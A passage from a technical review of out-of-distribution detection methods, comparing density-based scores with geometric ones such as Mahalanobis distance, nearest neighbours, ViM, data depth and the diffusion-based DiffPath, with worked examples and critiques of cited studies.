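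Le Lan and Dinh accept that representations carry useful assumptions, but say that their influence should fade as data accumulate. This happens in classification, where enough labels will correct a poor choice of coordinates. An operator with only familiar examples gets no such correction, however many examples there are. Default coordinates can also mislead without any tampering. Le Lan and Dinh generated an image of 15,625 random pixels, nearly all of them in shades of black. Going by the densities they report, about one in a thousand is white and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but a perfect density detector flags only the dark grey, because the blacks are spread over a thousand times as much colour space as the whites and so have the same density.

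They prefer density ratios because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The operator then has to specify the second density, which is an explicit guess about how the anomalies are distributed. Scoring by low density involves the same kind of guess, but leaves it implicit.

### Distances change too

Geometric scores have the same problem. Suppose the reference set has 100 of the standard normal numbers, the largest being 2.5. An input of 4 lies 1.5 from its nearest reference value, while a familiar input near 0 is on average about 0.01 from its own. After the change to u = F(x), the input lies only 0.006 from its nearest reference value, and familiar inputs are on average 0.005 from theirs. A nearest-neighbour detector would certainly flag 4 in the original coordinates but not in the new ones.

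Ordinary distances are more sensitive than density to how the axes are scaled. Stretching a single axis multiplies every density by the same constant, which leaves the ranking by density unchanged, but it can easily change which reference point is nearest.

The effect is large in practice. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) measures distances between a classifier's feature vectors after rescaling each vector to length 1. It reports that rescaling improved FPR95 on ImageNet, the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, by 61 percentage points. This implies a drop from about 99% to 38%. Familiar images tend to produce longer feature vectors, so without rescaling they can lie far from one another. Rescaling discards the lengths, so it is more than a change of coordinates, but the result shows how much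 distances depend on how the features are prepared.

### Three identities

Järve and colleagues describe several popular detectors, including those based on Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours, as "proxy density estimators". The relationship between score and density is exact for three detector scores.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector z lies from the mean μ of the familiar vectors, allowing for how widely they spread in each direction. Its square is

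D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix. The log-density of a normal distribution in m dimensions with the same mean and covariance is

log p(z) = −½ D² − ½ log det Σ − (m/2) log 2π.

In the log-density of a fitted normal distribution, only the squared Mahalanobis distance D² depends on z, so ranking inputs by Mahalanobis distance is the same as ranking them by low density. A detector that fits one mean per class with a shared covariance and takes the smallest distance ranks inputs by their density under the best-fitting class. If each class has its own covariance Σ, log det Σ differs between classes, and the detector has to include it in the score for the two rankings to match.

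The fitted density may not be the true one. Sun and colleagues rejected normality when they tested the features of each class. The distance can still separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs well when the unfamiliar ones lie outside any reasonable ellipsoid around the data.

A second identity covers the distance r_k from z to its k-th nearest neighbour among n reference vectors. A ball of radius r in m dimensions has volume c·r^m, where c depends only on m. If the density is roughly constant inside the ball, about n·p(z)·c·r^m reference vectors should fall there. Setting that number to k at radius r_k gives an estimate of the density:

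p̂(z) = k / (n · c · r_k^m), so −log p̂(z) = m log r_k + constant.

A larger distance always means a lower estimated density, so the two rank inputs identically. Sun and colleagues say that the distance "acts as a probability density estimation". They prove that, if OOD inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region of ID data, a threshold on the distance makes the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability of being ID. Much the same assumption makes low density optimal.

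The density values are hardly usable, because vectors of 512 numbers rescaled to length 1 lie on a surface of 511 dimensions, where doubling the distance divides the estimate by 2^511, or about 10^154. The estimate is also very coarse, since the ball has to be large enough to contain k reference vectors, but this coarseness helps with thin, dense regions. For example, the needle held one sample in a thousand but was ten times as dense as the disc. A reference set of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no points from the needle, so an input on it would usually be far from every reference point.

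The third score is the one that Li and colleagues use in UFCOD. It is a soft minimum of the distances from z to the n reference vectors z₁, …, zₙ:

s(z) = −T log Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖ / T).

The temperature T sets how strongly the nearest vectors dominate, and as T approaches 0 the score becomes the distance to the nearest one. A kernel density estimate places a small bump of probability on each reference vector and averages the bumps. With bumps that fall off exponentially, it is

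p̂(z) = (1 / nZ) Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖ / T),

where Z makes each bump contain a total probability of 1. Substituting one formula into the other gives

s(z) = −T log p̂(z) − T log(nZ).

The second term is the same for every input. UFCOD uses two features and T = 0.5, so Z = 2πT² ≈ 1.57, and its detector score converts directly into a density.

Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the method as "proximity-based rather than density-based scoring". They derive it as an optimal-transport distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to get from the input to the reference set. But if every reference vector must receive an equal share, as their definition of the reference distribution implies, there is only one way to move the probability, and the result is the average distance from the input to the reference vectors. Their formula lets the shares vary, so it does not give the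 optimal-transport distance to that distribution. Their experiment comparing density with geometry on one model sets a Gaussian mixture against Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and the soft minimum, but all four are density estimates.

### What survives of the contrast

The space in which a detector measures density matters most. On raw pixels, low density under the diffusion model of Kamkari and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10 and SVHN almost exactly backwards. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on a CIFAR-10 classifier's features, and low density under that model gave an AUROC of 0.933 for the same pair. Nearest neighbours in the same features gave 0.927. The two diffusion models differ in other ways, and the classifier had learned from class labels, but the gap is so large that there is little doubt the representation explains most of it.

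The number of dimensions determines how many examples it takes to cover the familiar region. UFCOD reduces each image to two numbers. Li and colleagues estimate that a two-dimensional grid 20 units across, with points one unit apart, would need 20², or 400, reference points, while the same grid over 3,072 pixel values would need 20^3,072. Their estimate for two dimensions is pessimistic. On CIFAR-10, the two numbers have standard deviations of 1.82 and 0.94, so a rectangle reaching two standard deviations either side of the mean contains only about 27 unit squares. A hundred examples could plausibly cover it, although two numbers can't preserve every difference between images.

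Detectors also differ in how much they have to estimate. A density model has to estimate how probability is distributed over every possible input, whereas a detector only has to rank the inputs it receives. For 512 features, Mahalanobis distance requires a mean and a covariance matrix with 131,328 distinct entries. A covariance matrix estimated from a hundred examples has no inverse, so the formula fails unless the operator simplifies the matrix or adds a regularizing term. The nearest-neighbour distance needs only a choice of k, and the soft minimum needs only a choice of T.

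A more complex density estimate can do better or worse than a simple one. On CIFAR-10 features, Järve and colleagues' diffusion density had an AUROC of 0.873 for near-OOD inputs, compared with 0.692 for a normal distribution and 0.596 for a kernel density estimate. On the 200 ImageNet classes, the diffusion density fell to 0.522, below the normal distribution's 0.709, and they suspect that their model was too small. Nearest neighbours scored 0.906 and 0.816 on the same two tests. On CIFAR-10, that is far above the kernel estimate, even though both methods estimate density from distances to reference points. Differences in scaling and kernel width could well explain the gap.

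### Dimension, direction and path

Some geometric quantities aren't densities of the input. Local intrinsic dimension is the clearest case, since a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves it unchanged. It therefore satisfies the invariance principle in theory, although practical estimates depend on a cutoff and hence on scale.

A score based on the direction of a feature vector differs from a density score, because two vectors can point the same way but have very different lengths, and so very different densities.

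Diffusion models provide a third kind of quantity, the shape of the path that an input follows as noise is added or removed. DiffPath, a 2024 method by Heng and colleagues, uses how fast this path changes and how sharply it curves. Both depend on the score function, which measures how steeply the log-density changes but not how high it is. Suppose two well-separated clusters have the same shape, but one holds 99.9% of the familiar data and the other 0.1%. The gradients around the two centres are the same, but the density is 999 times higher in the first. A detector that uses gradients will treat the clusters alike until the noise is heavy enough to blur them together. This is an advantage if the small cluster is a rare but legitimate kind of image.

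A detector that computes such quantities still needs a rule for which values are normal, and that rule usually relies on density. UFCOD summarises the score function along a path in two numbers, then fits a kernel density estimate to those numbers from the reference set. "Geometry over density" therefore describes only the first step, computing the features.

### Data depth

Data depth is another statistical measure of how central a point is. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues use a version called lens depth in *Combining Statistical Depth and Fermat Distance for Uncertainty Quantification*. Lens depth is the probability that a new point is at least as close to each of two randomly drawn familiar points as those two are to each other. With a finite reference set, the detector computes the share of pairs that meet this condition, and a low depth means the new point is unfamiliar.

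For single numbers, a point's depth is the probability that it lies between two random data points, which is 2F(x)(1 − F(x)). For the standard normal data, this gives 0.5 at 0 and about 0.00006 at 4. Changing coordinates to u = F(x) doesn't change either value, because it preserves the order of the points. Depth therefore still separates 0 from 4 after the change, although density no longer does. But depth fails if the familiar data form two equal clusters with an empty gap between them, because a point in the gap has a depth of 0.5, the highest possible, despite having almost no density.

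In more dimensions, depth depends on the choice of distance, and ordinary straight-line distance works badly for curved clusters. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use the Fermat distance, which is measured along routes that hop between points in the familiar data. Each hop adds its length raised to a power α, and the distance is the smallest total over all routes. If α = 3, a single hop of length 10 adds 1,000, while ten hops of length 1 add only 10. The routes with the smallest totals therefore run through dense regions and follow the shape of the data. With enough data, the Fermat distance approaches the length of a path weighted by a negative power of the density, so the score combines density and geometry by construction.

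The original definition started every route at the familiar point nearest the input and ignored the distance between them, so an input far from all the data had the same depth as its nearest neighbour. Nguyen and colleagues corrected this by counting the step from the input to that point in the route's length.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, depth in a classifier's features had an AUROC of 0.892, against 0.864 for a normal distribution fitted to each class. The gap was wider (0.806 against 0.759) when the classifier was trained on nine CIFAR-10 classes and the tenth was unfamiliar, presumably because the exact shape of a cluster matters more when the unfamiliar inputs lie close to it. With a larger network and a smoothness constraint in training, the normal distributions did slightly better than depth on CIFAR-100, at 0.913 against 0.906.

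The calculation uses every pair of reference points, so the amount of computation grows with the square of their number. Nguyen and colleagues compute depth separately for each class, because treating all the familiar data as one distribution gave poor results. For the CIFAR-100 test they used 500 labelled examples from each of ten classes, far more than the hundred or so unlabelled images in the few-shot task.

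## Which geometric features of a network reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Most geometric detectors use a trained network's features and differ mainly in which directions of the feature space they treat as important. If familiar inputs barely vary in some direction, a deviation there could be a strong sign of an unfamiliar input or just noise, and we can't tell which from familiar examples alone.

### Six detectors on two features

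Suppose a classifier reduces every image to two features, z = (z₁, z₂). It has two equally common classes, A and B, with means at (3, 0) and (−3, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. The classifier assigns two new images, P and Q, to class A. Image P, at (5, 0), is two standard deviations from the class mean in the first feature. Image Q, at (3, 0.5), is five standard deviations from the class mean in the second.

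The Mahalanobis detector with one mean per class and a shared covariance scores an input by its squared Mahalanobis distance D² from the nearest class mean. In effect, it divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance within classes in that direction. P deviates by 2 in a direction with variance 1, so it scores 2² / 1 = 4. Q deviates by only 0.5, but in a direction with variance 0.01, so it scores 0.5² / 0.01 = 25. The detector assumes that every class follows a normal distribution of the same shape, and that deviations matter more in directions where familiar inputs vary less.

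Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the squared distance to a single normal distribution, fitted to all the familiar data, from the squared distance to the nearest class. In the example, that single distribution has mean (0, 0) and variances 10 and 0.01. P scores 4 − 25/10 = 1.5, and Q scores 25 − (9/10 + 25) = −0.9. An image exactly at the centre of class A also scores −0.9, so the score doesn't mark Q as unfamiliar. Deviations in the second feature cancel because both classes have the same mean and spread in that feature. The method assumes that directions which don't separate the classes contain only noise.

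Length-normalised Mahalanobis distance (Mahalanobis++) divides each feature vector by its length before fitting the means and covariance. P becomes (1, 0), almost exactly the centre of class A. Q points 9.5 degrees away from that centre, compared with about 2 degrees for a typical familiar image. The method assumes that length is irrelevant to whether an input is familiar. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) uses it because feature lengths in vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, can vary too much to fit a normal distribution. The paper also measures distance to the predicted class instead of the nearest one, so that each class can have its own threshold.

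The nearest-neighbour detector needs no model of the classes' shape, but it weights distance equally in all directions. If the reference set contains (2, 0.1), (3, −0.1) and (4, 0), P is 1 away from its nearest neighbour and Q is 0.6 away.

ViM (virtual-logit matching) finds the main subspace, the directions that contain most of the familiar data's variance, and measures how much of a feature vector lies outside it. In the example, the main subspace is the first axis, so this residual is 0 for P and 0.5 for Q. ViM then scales the residual so that its average on the training data equals the average highest logit, where logits are the raw class scores that the classifier converts into probabilities. It treats the scaled residual as the logit of an extra class and uses the probability of that class as the detector score.

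Suppose the logits for A and B are z₁ and −z₁. The highest logit then averages about 3 and the residual about 0.08, so the scaling factor, which is their ratio, is 37.5. Q gets an extra logit of about 19 and a score close to 1. An average familiar image scores about 0.5, and P scores less than 0.01 because it has no residual and a high logit for A. ViM relies on unfamiliar inputs leaving the main subspace or lowering the classifier's confidence.

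Some detectors rely on neural collapse, a pattern that emerges late in classifier training. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, and the class means end up at equal lengths and equal angles from one another. The classifier's weight vector for each class also lines up with that class's mean. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, Neural Collapse Inspired (NCI). It subtracts the overall mean from z, checks how closely the result points along the predicted class's weight vector, and adds a term for the length of the features. P lines up exactly with the weight vector, and Q is 9.5 degrees off. *MahaVar* (2026) uses another sign of collapse, that a familiar input is much closer to one class mean than to the others, so it takes into account the variance of an input's distances to the class means. Both methods work best if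 the familiar features have collapsed.

| Detector | Image P, at (5, 0) | Image Q, at (3, 0.5) | More unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 4 | 25 | Q |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 1.5 | −0.9 | P |
| Length-normalised Mahalanobis | near the class centre | far from the class centre | Q |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 0.6 | P |
| ViM | below 0.01 | close to 1 | Q |
| NCI (angle only) | 0° | 9.5° | Q |

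Which ranking is better depends on what the second feature represents. If it responds to the type of camera, Q probably comes from a new type of camera, but if it is noise, P is the better candidate for an unfamiliar input.

How well a detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs can depend on which layer it uses. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) applies length-normalised Mahalanobis distance to two collections of surgical video, and the first block of a network separates them very differently from its second-to-last layer. A detector can combine layers, but learning how much weight to give each one takes real or synthetic OOD examples. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), for example, combines early and late layers but calibrates its detector on real SVHN images. Some changes to an input can make it look more familiar than usual. *OOD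 Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance on brain recordings beat other classifier-based detectors when the channels were in the wrong order, but did worse than guessing after a high-pass filter. Presumably the filter removes variation, which moves the features towards the centre of the familiar data.

### Mahalanobis distance across pretrained models

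Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, tested how much the choice of network matters by comparing 22 pretrained vision transformers, with ImageNet as the familiar data. They fitted the class means and shared covariance to ImageNet's training images, then tested the detectors on its validation images and five OOD datasets. The OOD datasets included close-up textures, photographs of plants and animals, and NINCO, which its makers checked by hand for stray ImageNet objects.

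The plain Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95 over the five datasets ranged from 25% to 57%, depending on the network. A network's classification accuracy was a poor predictor of its detection performance. One network with 78.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 35.7%, while another with 85.5% accuracy had a worse FPR95 of 40.2%.

Relative Mahalanobis distance helped most with networks trained on larger image collections but not on ImageNet's thousand classes. For one of these, it lowered the average FPR95 from 56.5% to 36.7%. But for DINOv2, which was trained without class labels, it raised the average from 33.8% to 41.4%. This may be because relative distance discounts directions that don't separate ImageNet classes, and those directions could still help detect unfamiliar inputs in DINOv2.

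Janiak and colleagues also recomputed the distance from only some of the directions. One network did best with mainly the directions in which familiar features vary least. For others, a few high-variance directions were nearly enough, so no fixed rule about which directions to keep would suit all of these networks.

They found two properties of the familiar features that together predict how well the detectors work. The first is the local intrinsic dimension m, which they estimate from the distances r₁ to r₅₀ between a feature vector and its 50 nearest neighbours:

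m = 1 / average of log(r₅₀ / r_j).

In a space of m dimensions, the number of neighbours within distance r grows like r^m. When m is large, most of the 50 neighbours therefore lie near the maximum distance, which makes the logarithms small. The researchers average m over the dataset.

The second property is how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next when the directions are sorted by variance. It is measured by the steepness |s| of a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the variances. If |s| is 0.01, each direction has about 1% less variance than the one before. Across networks and versions of the detector, a lower product m|s| was associated with better detection.

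Their explanation for this doesn't quite fit. They argue that classes must be tight when the features have a low local dimension but can be looser when it is high. But they also say that a steep slope indicates tight classes, and a steep slope raises the product, which goes with worse detection. The product seems to be a useful empirical predictor, but the reason it works seems poorly understood.

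They then used the product to choose how much to normalise the features:

φ_β(z) = z / ‖z‖^β.

This scaling keeps the direction of z and changes its length from ‖z‖ to ‖z‖^(1−β). If two vectors have lengths 2 and 8, the second is four times as long as the first after scaling with β = 0, twice as long with β = 0.5, and equally long with β = 1. A negative β increases the ratio, and a β above 1 makes the originally longer vector the shorter one. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets.

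To choose β without OOD examples, Janiak and colleagues compute m|s| for a range of β values between −2 and 2. Excluding the two endpoints, they pick the β whose product differs most from the average of the products at the endpoints. This usually selects the highest product, even though networks with low products tended to detect OOD inputs well. They acknowledge that a pattern across networks may not hold within a single network. They explain the rule by how much the logarithm of the detector score varies among familiar inputs, which they approximate from m, s and the curvature of the variances. But as β changes, the approximation has a median rank correlation of only 0.54 with the actual variation, so this explanation is fairly weak support for the rule.

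The gain from choosing β was small. The figures below are the average FPR95 over 21 of the networks and all five OOD datasets.

| Detector | Original features | Length 1 (β = 1) | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 40.4% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 38.3% | 37.5% | 37.3% |

ViM averaged 37.7% and nearest neighbours 42.3%. Most of the improvement comes from ordinary length normalisation. The chosen β raised the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 from 37.0% to 40.2% for one network and lowered it from 53.4% to 40.6% for another. The method also needs class labels to compute within-class variance, and these experiments estimated the covariance from ImageNet's full training set, so they don't show whether the method would work with a hundred unlabelled images.

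### Neural collapse and the choice of detector

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier asked whether an operator can use a network's geometry to choose a detector. They compared 20 detectors on two kinds of classifier, a convolutional network (which applies small filters across an image) and a fine-tuned vision transformer. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

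On the convolutional networks, detectors based on logits did best with near-OOD inputs. Detectors based on class means, decision boundaries or nearest neighbours became more competitive as the inputs became less similar to the familiar data. On the transformers, the best detectors for mid- and far-OOD inputs mostly measured how much of the feature vector lay outside a main subspace, as ViM does.

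One study used eight measures of neural collapse, such as how equal the angles between class means are. The out-of-distribution detectors tended to rank in a similar order on networks with similar values, with correlations between 0.31 and 0.68. Detectors that compare features with class means or decision boundaries did better in strongly collapsed networks, and those based on gradients or reconstruction did better in weakly collapsed ones.

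They then trained a simple model to predict a shortlist of detectors from these measures, fitting it to one family of convolutional networks and testing it on another. Their error measure, AUGRC, reflects how many failures remain among the inputs that a detector accepts, averaged over all thresholds. Compared with always using the best single detector, the shortlist reduced the excess error over an ideal choice from 2.07 to 1.02 for near-OOD inputs and from 2.40 to 0.39 for far-OOD inputs.

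Those numbers overstate the method's advantage over the fixed baselines, because the evaluation counts only the best detector on a shortlist that typically contains four to seven, while each baseline is a single detector. An operator without OOD examples couldn't tell which detector on the list was best. The model also takes as input whether the unfamiliar data will be near, mid or far, which an operator usually doesn't know. The correlations are still good evidence that geometry affects which detectors work.

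Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried projecting features onto the main subspace before scoring them. On convolutional networks, this improved the Mahalanobis detector in 50 of 64 comparisons, even though the projection discards the part of the features that ViM uses to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### How training on one domain hides a change of domain

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet contain many kinds of scene, but a hospital's training images might all be tissue slides from the same scanner. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that a classifier trained on such uniform data loses the features that would reveal an image from a different domain. They call this domain-sensitivity collapse.

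A linear model shows how training can make a network's features insensitive to a change of domain. Let the label y be 1 or −1 and the input be x = y·a + s, where a is the direction that separates the classes and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes features z = Ax, and training penalises large weights. Responding to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without improving the classification, so the best A maps those directions to zero. If a new domain shifts the input by some δ perpendicular to a, then Aδ = 0 and the features don't change.

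Deep networks suppress these directions without erasing them completely. To measure how far this goes, Yang, Kar and colleagues use the effective rank of the features,

r = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i),

where p_i is the share of the total variance in direction i. If the variance is spread evenly over k directions, r equals k. They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 2,048 features, on eight single-domain datasets: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. On six of them, the effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of classes. Rocks and waste were the exceptions, at about 62 and 13 times, because images within each class vary so much.

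They also derive a bound on how well nearest-neighbour detection can work after such a collapse. If familiar and unfamiliar features look alike within the class subspace, and both lie on average no further than about τ outside it, then under this bound their nearest-neighbour scores differ by at most 4τ² on average. The bound is too strong, because if all familiar features lie exactly in the subspace and all unfamiliar ones lie τ outside it, the scores differ by τ, which exceeds 4τ² whenever τ is below 0.25. The argument supports a weaker limit proportional to τ, so after a severe collapse the scores still differ too little to be of much use for detection.

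Mahalanobis distance can also miss a deviation in a feature that training has shrunk, because estimated covariances usually need a small constant added to each variance to make the calculation stable. In the two-feature example, suppose training shrinks the second feature a hundredfold. Q's deviation falls to 0.005 and the standard deviation to 0.001, so Q's squared distance is still 25 without the constant. Adding a constant of 0.01 reduces it to 0.0025.

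The experiments suggest that some signal usually survives collapse. In 28 of 30 random splits across the six severely collapsed datasets, unfamiliar images had more of their features outside the class subspace than familiar ones did. The Mahalanobis detector also did much better than nearest neighbours on images from other domains, as we would expect if dividing by small variances recovers part of that signal.

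The proposed remedy, teacher-guided training, uses a frozen DINOv2 network as a teacher. Because DINOv2 has learned from many domains, its features retain information that a tissue classifier would discard. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's features and removes the directions that separate the class means. This leaves a vector u that mostly reflects style, texture and how the image was made. A small extra network h has to predict the direction of u from the student classifier's features z. The training loss is

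L = L_class + λ · average of [1 − cos(h(z), u)],

where L_class is the usual classification loss and λ sets the weight of the second task. The student can only do well on that task by keeping information about the domain. After training, the developers discard the teacher and the extra network, so the classifier costs no more to run than before.

Yang, Kar and colleagues held back about a third of the classes in each dataset as unfamiliar classes from the same domain. For unfamiliar domains, they used standard image datasets and chest X-rays. The table gives average FPR95, here the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

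| Detector on ResNet-50 features | Other domains: ordinary training | Other domains: with teacher | New classes: ordinary training | New classes: with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| NCI | 44.8% | 28.1% | 76.5% | 71.3% |

The remedy clearly helps, and it slightly improved average classification accuracy, although accuracy on yoga poses fell by 4.1 percentage points. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 splits, which supports the proposed mechanism. Detection improved much less when the student was a DINOv2 network fine-tuned on the single domain. With that student, the Mahalanobis detector improved only from 22.3% to 21.5% on other domains, perhaps because the teacher added little.

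Running the Mahalanobis detector directly on the frozen teacher's features gave an FPR95 of 1.1% for other domains and 81.2% for new classes. So an operator who can run a second network may detect a change of domain better by using the teacher directly than by distilling it into the classifier. For new classes, even the best of these detectors wrongly flags more than half of familiar images, and the general-purpose features that detect a change of domain almost perfectly do worst.

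### Do supervised features answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the problem goes beyond particular detectors or datasets. The operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but a feature-based detector measures whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. Training a classifier only on familiar classes does not require it to learn features that would make the two equivalent.

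They illustrate this with a network trained to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks. When they tested it on dogs, Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped.

To see how common such overlap is, they took four networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar and unfamiliar images. Even with examples of both, it couldn't fully separate them on the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible for any feature-based method. That is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear detector can sometimes separate data that a linear one can't, such as a cluster surrounded by a ring. Still, a large error by a classifier trained on both kinds of image does suggest that the features lack much of the information needed to tell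 them apart.

The Mahalanobis detector can fail in a second way, even when the features contain the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs. Most directions are irrelevant to a given detection task but still add noise to the distance. Li, Lu and colleagues used OOD examples to find the most useful subspace for each task, which raised the detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. The useful subspace differed between tasks, and choosing it for one unfamiliar dataset made detection of the others worse.

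Describing the familiar data better didn't improve detection. When the covariance in the usual Mahalanobis model of ResNet-50's ImageNet features was gradually replaced with one that treats all directions equally, the model fitted the familiar data less and less well, but detection steadily improved. The low-variance directions that Mahalanobis distance emphasises were apparently mostly noise for this network, although the best results for one of Janiak and colleagues' networks depended on them.

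Making models larger reduces the problem slowly. With a very large DINOv2 network pretrained on internet-scale data, the linear classifier still had an error above 5% on ImageNet-OOD, whose new classes look much like ImageNet's.

Some apparent failures may come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) investigated a document classifier whose detectors did badly on memos, the supposedly unfamiliar class. Memos were in both the classifier's training data and the detectors' reference data, so the detectors correctly treated them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained the classifier, the AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.937 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.634 to 0.924 for nearest neighbours.

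That reply applies only to faulty tests, and Balachandran's corrected experiments largely support the original criticism. He switched off parts of each network, measured how its features responded, and trained a linear classifier on these responses, labeled by whether the input was familiar or unfamiliar. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00 across 19 clean tests, and no detector fitted only to familiar examples matched it. For one class of online discussion posts, the classifier reached 0.88, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. He also checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and found no sign that this kind of error is common.

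A better reply is that the objection rules out only a universal detector. An operator who expects particular changes can still build a useful one by choosing a representation that preserves them. The frozen teacher's 1.1% error on other domains shows how well this can work, so the limits of narrowly trained classifiers don't apply to every representation. But the test probably favoured the teacher, because DINOv2's training seems to have covered the kinds of image in most of the unfamiliar datasets. Yang, Kar and colleagues added chest X-rays to test it on something outside that training. The 1.1% averages the X-ray result with the others, so it may understate the error on domains that are also new to the teacher.

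The reply is much weaker for new classes. Li, Lu and colleagues suggest training the classifier with an extra class for everything else, but this works only if the examples in that class resemble the unfamiliar inputs that appear later. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines.

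## Can one diffusion model serve domains it was not trained on?

A diffusion model learns without labels to remove noise from every part of an image, so it can discard less detail than a classifier, which can ignore anything that doesn't help separate its classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) asked whether one such model, frozen after training, could detect out-of-distribution inputs for many in-distribution datasets. Their method, DiffPath, works well when the out-of-distribution images are of a very different kind, but its results depend heavily on the images used to train the model.

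### Noise and the score function

Training a diffusion model begins with adding random noise to clean images. At noise level t, the noisy version of a clean image x₀ is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + σ_t · ε, with σ_t² = 1 − ᾱ_t,

where ε contains one standard normal random number per pixel value. As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from 1 to almost 0 and the image fades into pure noise. If ᾱ_t is 0.64, for example, x_t is 0.8 times the clean image plus 0.6 times the noise. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise. Training minimises the squared error between this prediction, ε_θ(x_t, t), and the true ε. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time.

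The prediction also gives the score function, the gradient of the log-density. Suppose there were only one clean image. Its noisy versions would follow a normal distribution with mean √ᾱ_t · x₀ and standard deviation σ_t, so the gradient at x_t would be

−(x_t − √ᾱ_t · x₀) / σ_t² = −ε / σ_t.

With many clean images, several could have produced the same x_t. The gradient is then the average of −ε/σ_t over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is given x_t. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the same weighted average of ε, so for a well-trained network

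∇ log p_t(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / σ_t.

This relationship holds for noisy images from the base distribution. A model trained on faces still returns a prediction when given a chest X-ray, but its training does not guarantee that the prediction is the score function for X-rays.

### From a path to six numbers

DiffPath carries an image towards noise and records the model's predictions on the way:

1. Resize the image to the model's resolution and predict the noise in it.
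2. Use the prediction to estimate the clean image. Mix that estimate with the same predicted noise at the next, higher noise level, and predict again. Ten steps take the image close to pure noise. This is DDIM, a standard way of generating images, run in reverse. It adds no fresh random noise, so an image always follows the same path.
3. Subtract each prediction from the next and divide by the length of the time step.
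4. Add up the predictions over all pixel values and steps, then their squares, then their cubes. Do the same with the changes from step 3. This gives six numbers.
5. Compute the six numbers for the familiar training images and fit a density to them, using a mixture of many normal distributions. A new image is unfamiliar if its six numbers have low density under this mixture.

Only the last step depends on the domain. It uses the whole familiar training set (50,000 images for CIFAR-10), so DiffPath is cross-domain but not few-shot.

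Heng and colleagues interpret the predictions as the path's rate of change and the differences between them as its curvature. They say they leave out two terms of the full curvature formula to save computation. But both the image and the noise level change between steps, so the differences appear to include those terms already.

Keeping the odd powers preserves information about sign. A simpler version, DiffPath-1D, uses only the squared changes and can't distinguish CIFAR-10 images from their negatives (AUROC 0.500). Using the six numbers raises the AUROC to 0.994.

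### What the theorem leaves open

The argument for DiffPath starts from a theorem about two distributions of images, φ and ψ, each with its own perfectly trained diffusion model. It states that

KL(φ‖ψ) = ½ ∫ (g_t² / σ_t²) · E_φ‖ε_φ(x_t, t) − ε_ψ(x_t, t)‖² dt,

where g_t sets how quickly noise enters. (The published formula divides by σ_t, but the paper's own definitions give σ_t².) If the two distributions differ, the two models' predictions must therefore differ somewhere along the way to pure noise.

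A detector has only one model and no unfamiliar data, so it can't compute this difference. Heng and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the observation that models trained on ImageNet or on faces map other kinds of images to something close to random noise, although traces of the original sometimes remain. They also note that the theorem doesn't determine whether familiar or unfamiliar images will have the larger predictions, so DiffPath fits a density to the familiar values and flags departures in either direction.

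Another gap is that DiffPath measures the size of one prediction, while the theorem concerns the distance between two, which can be large even when their sizes are equal.

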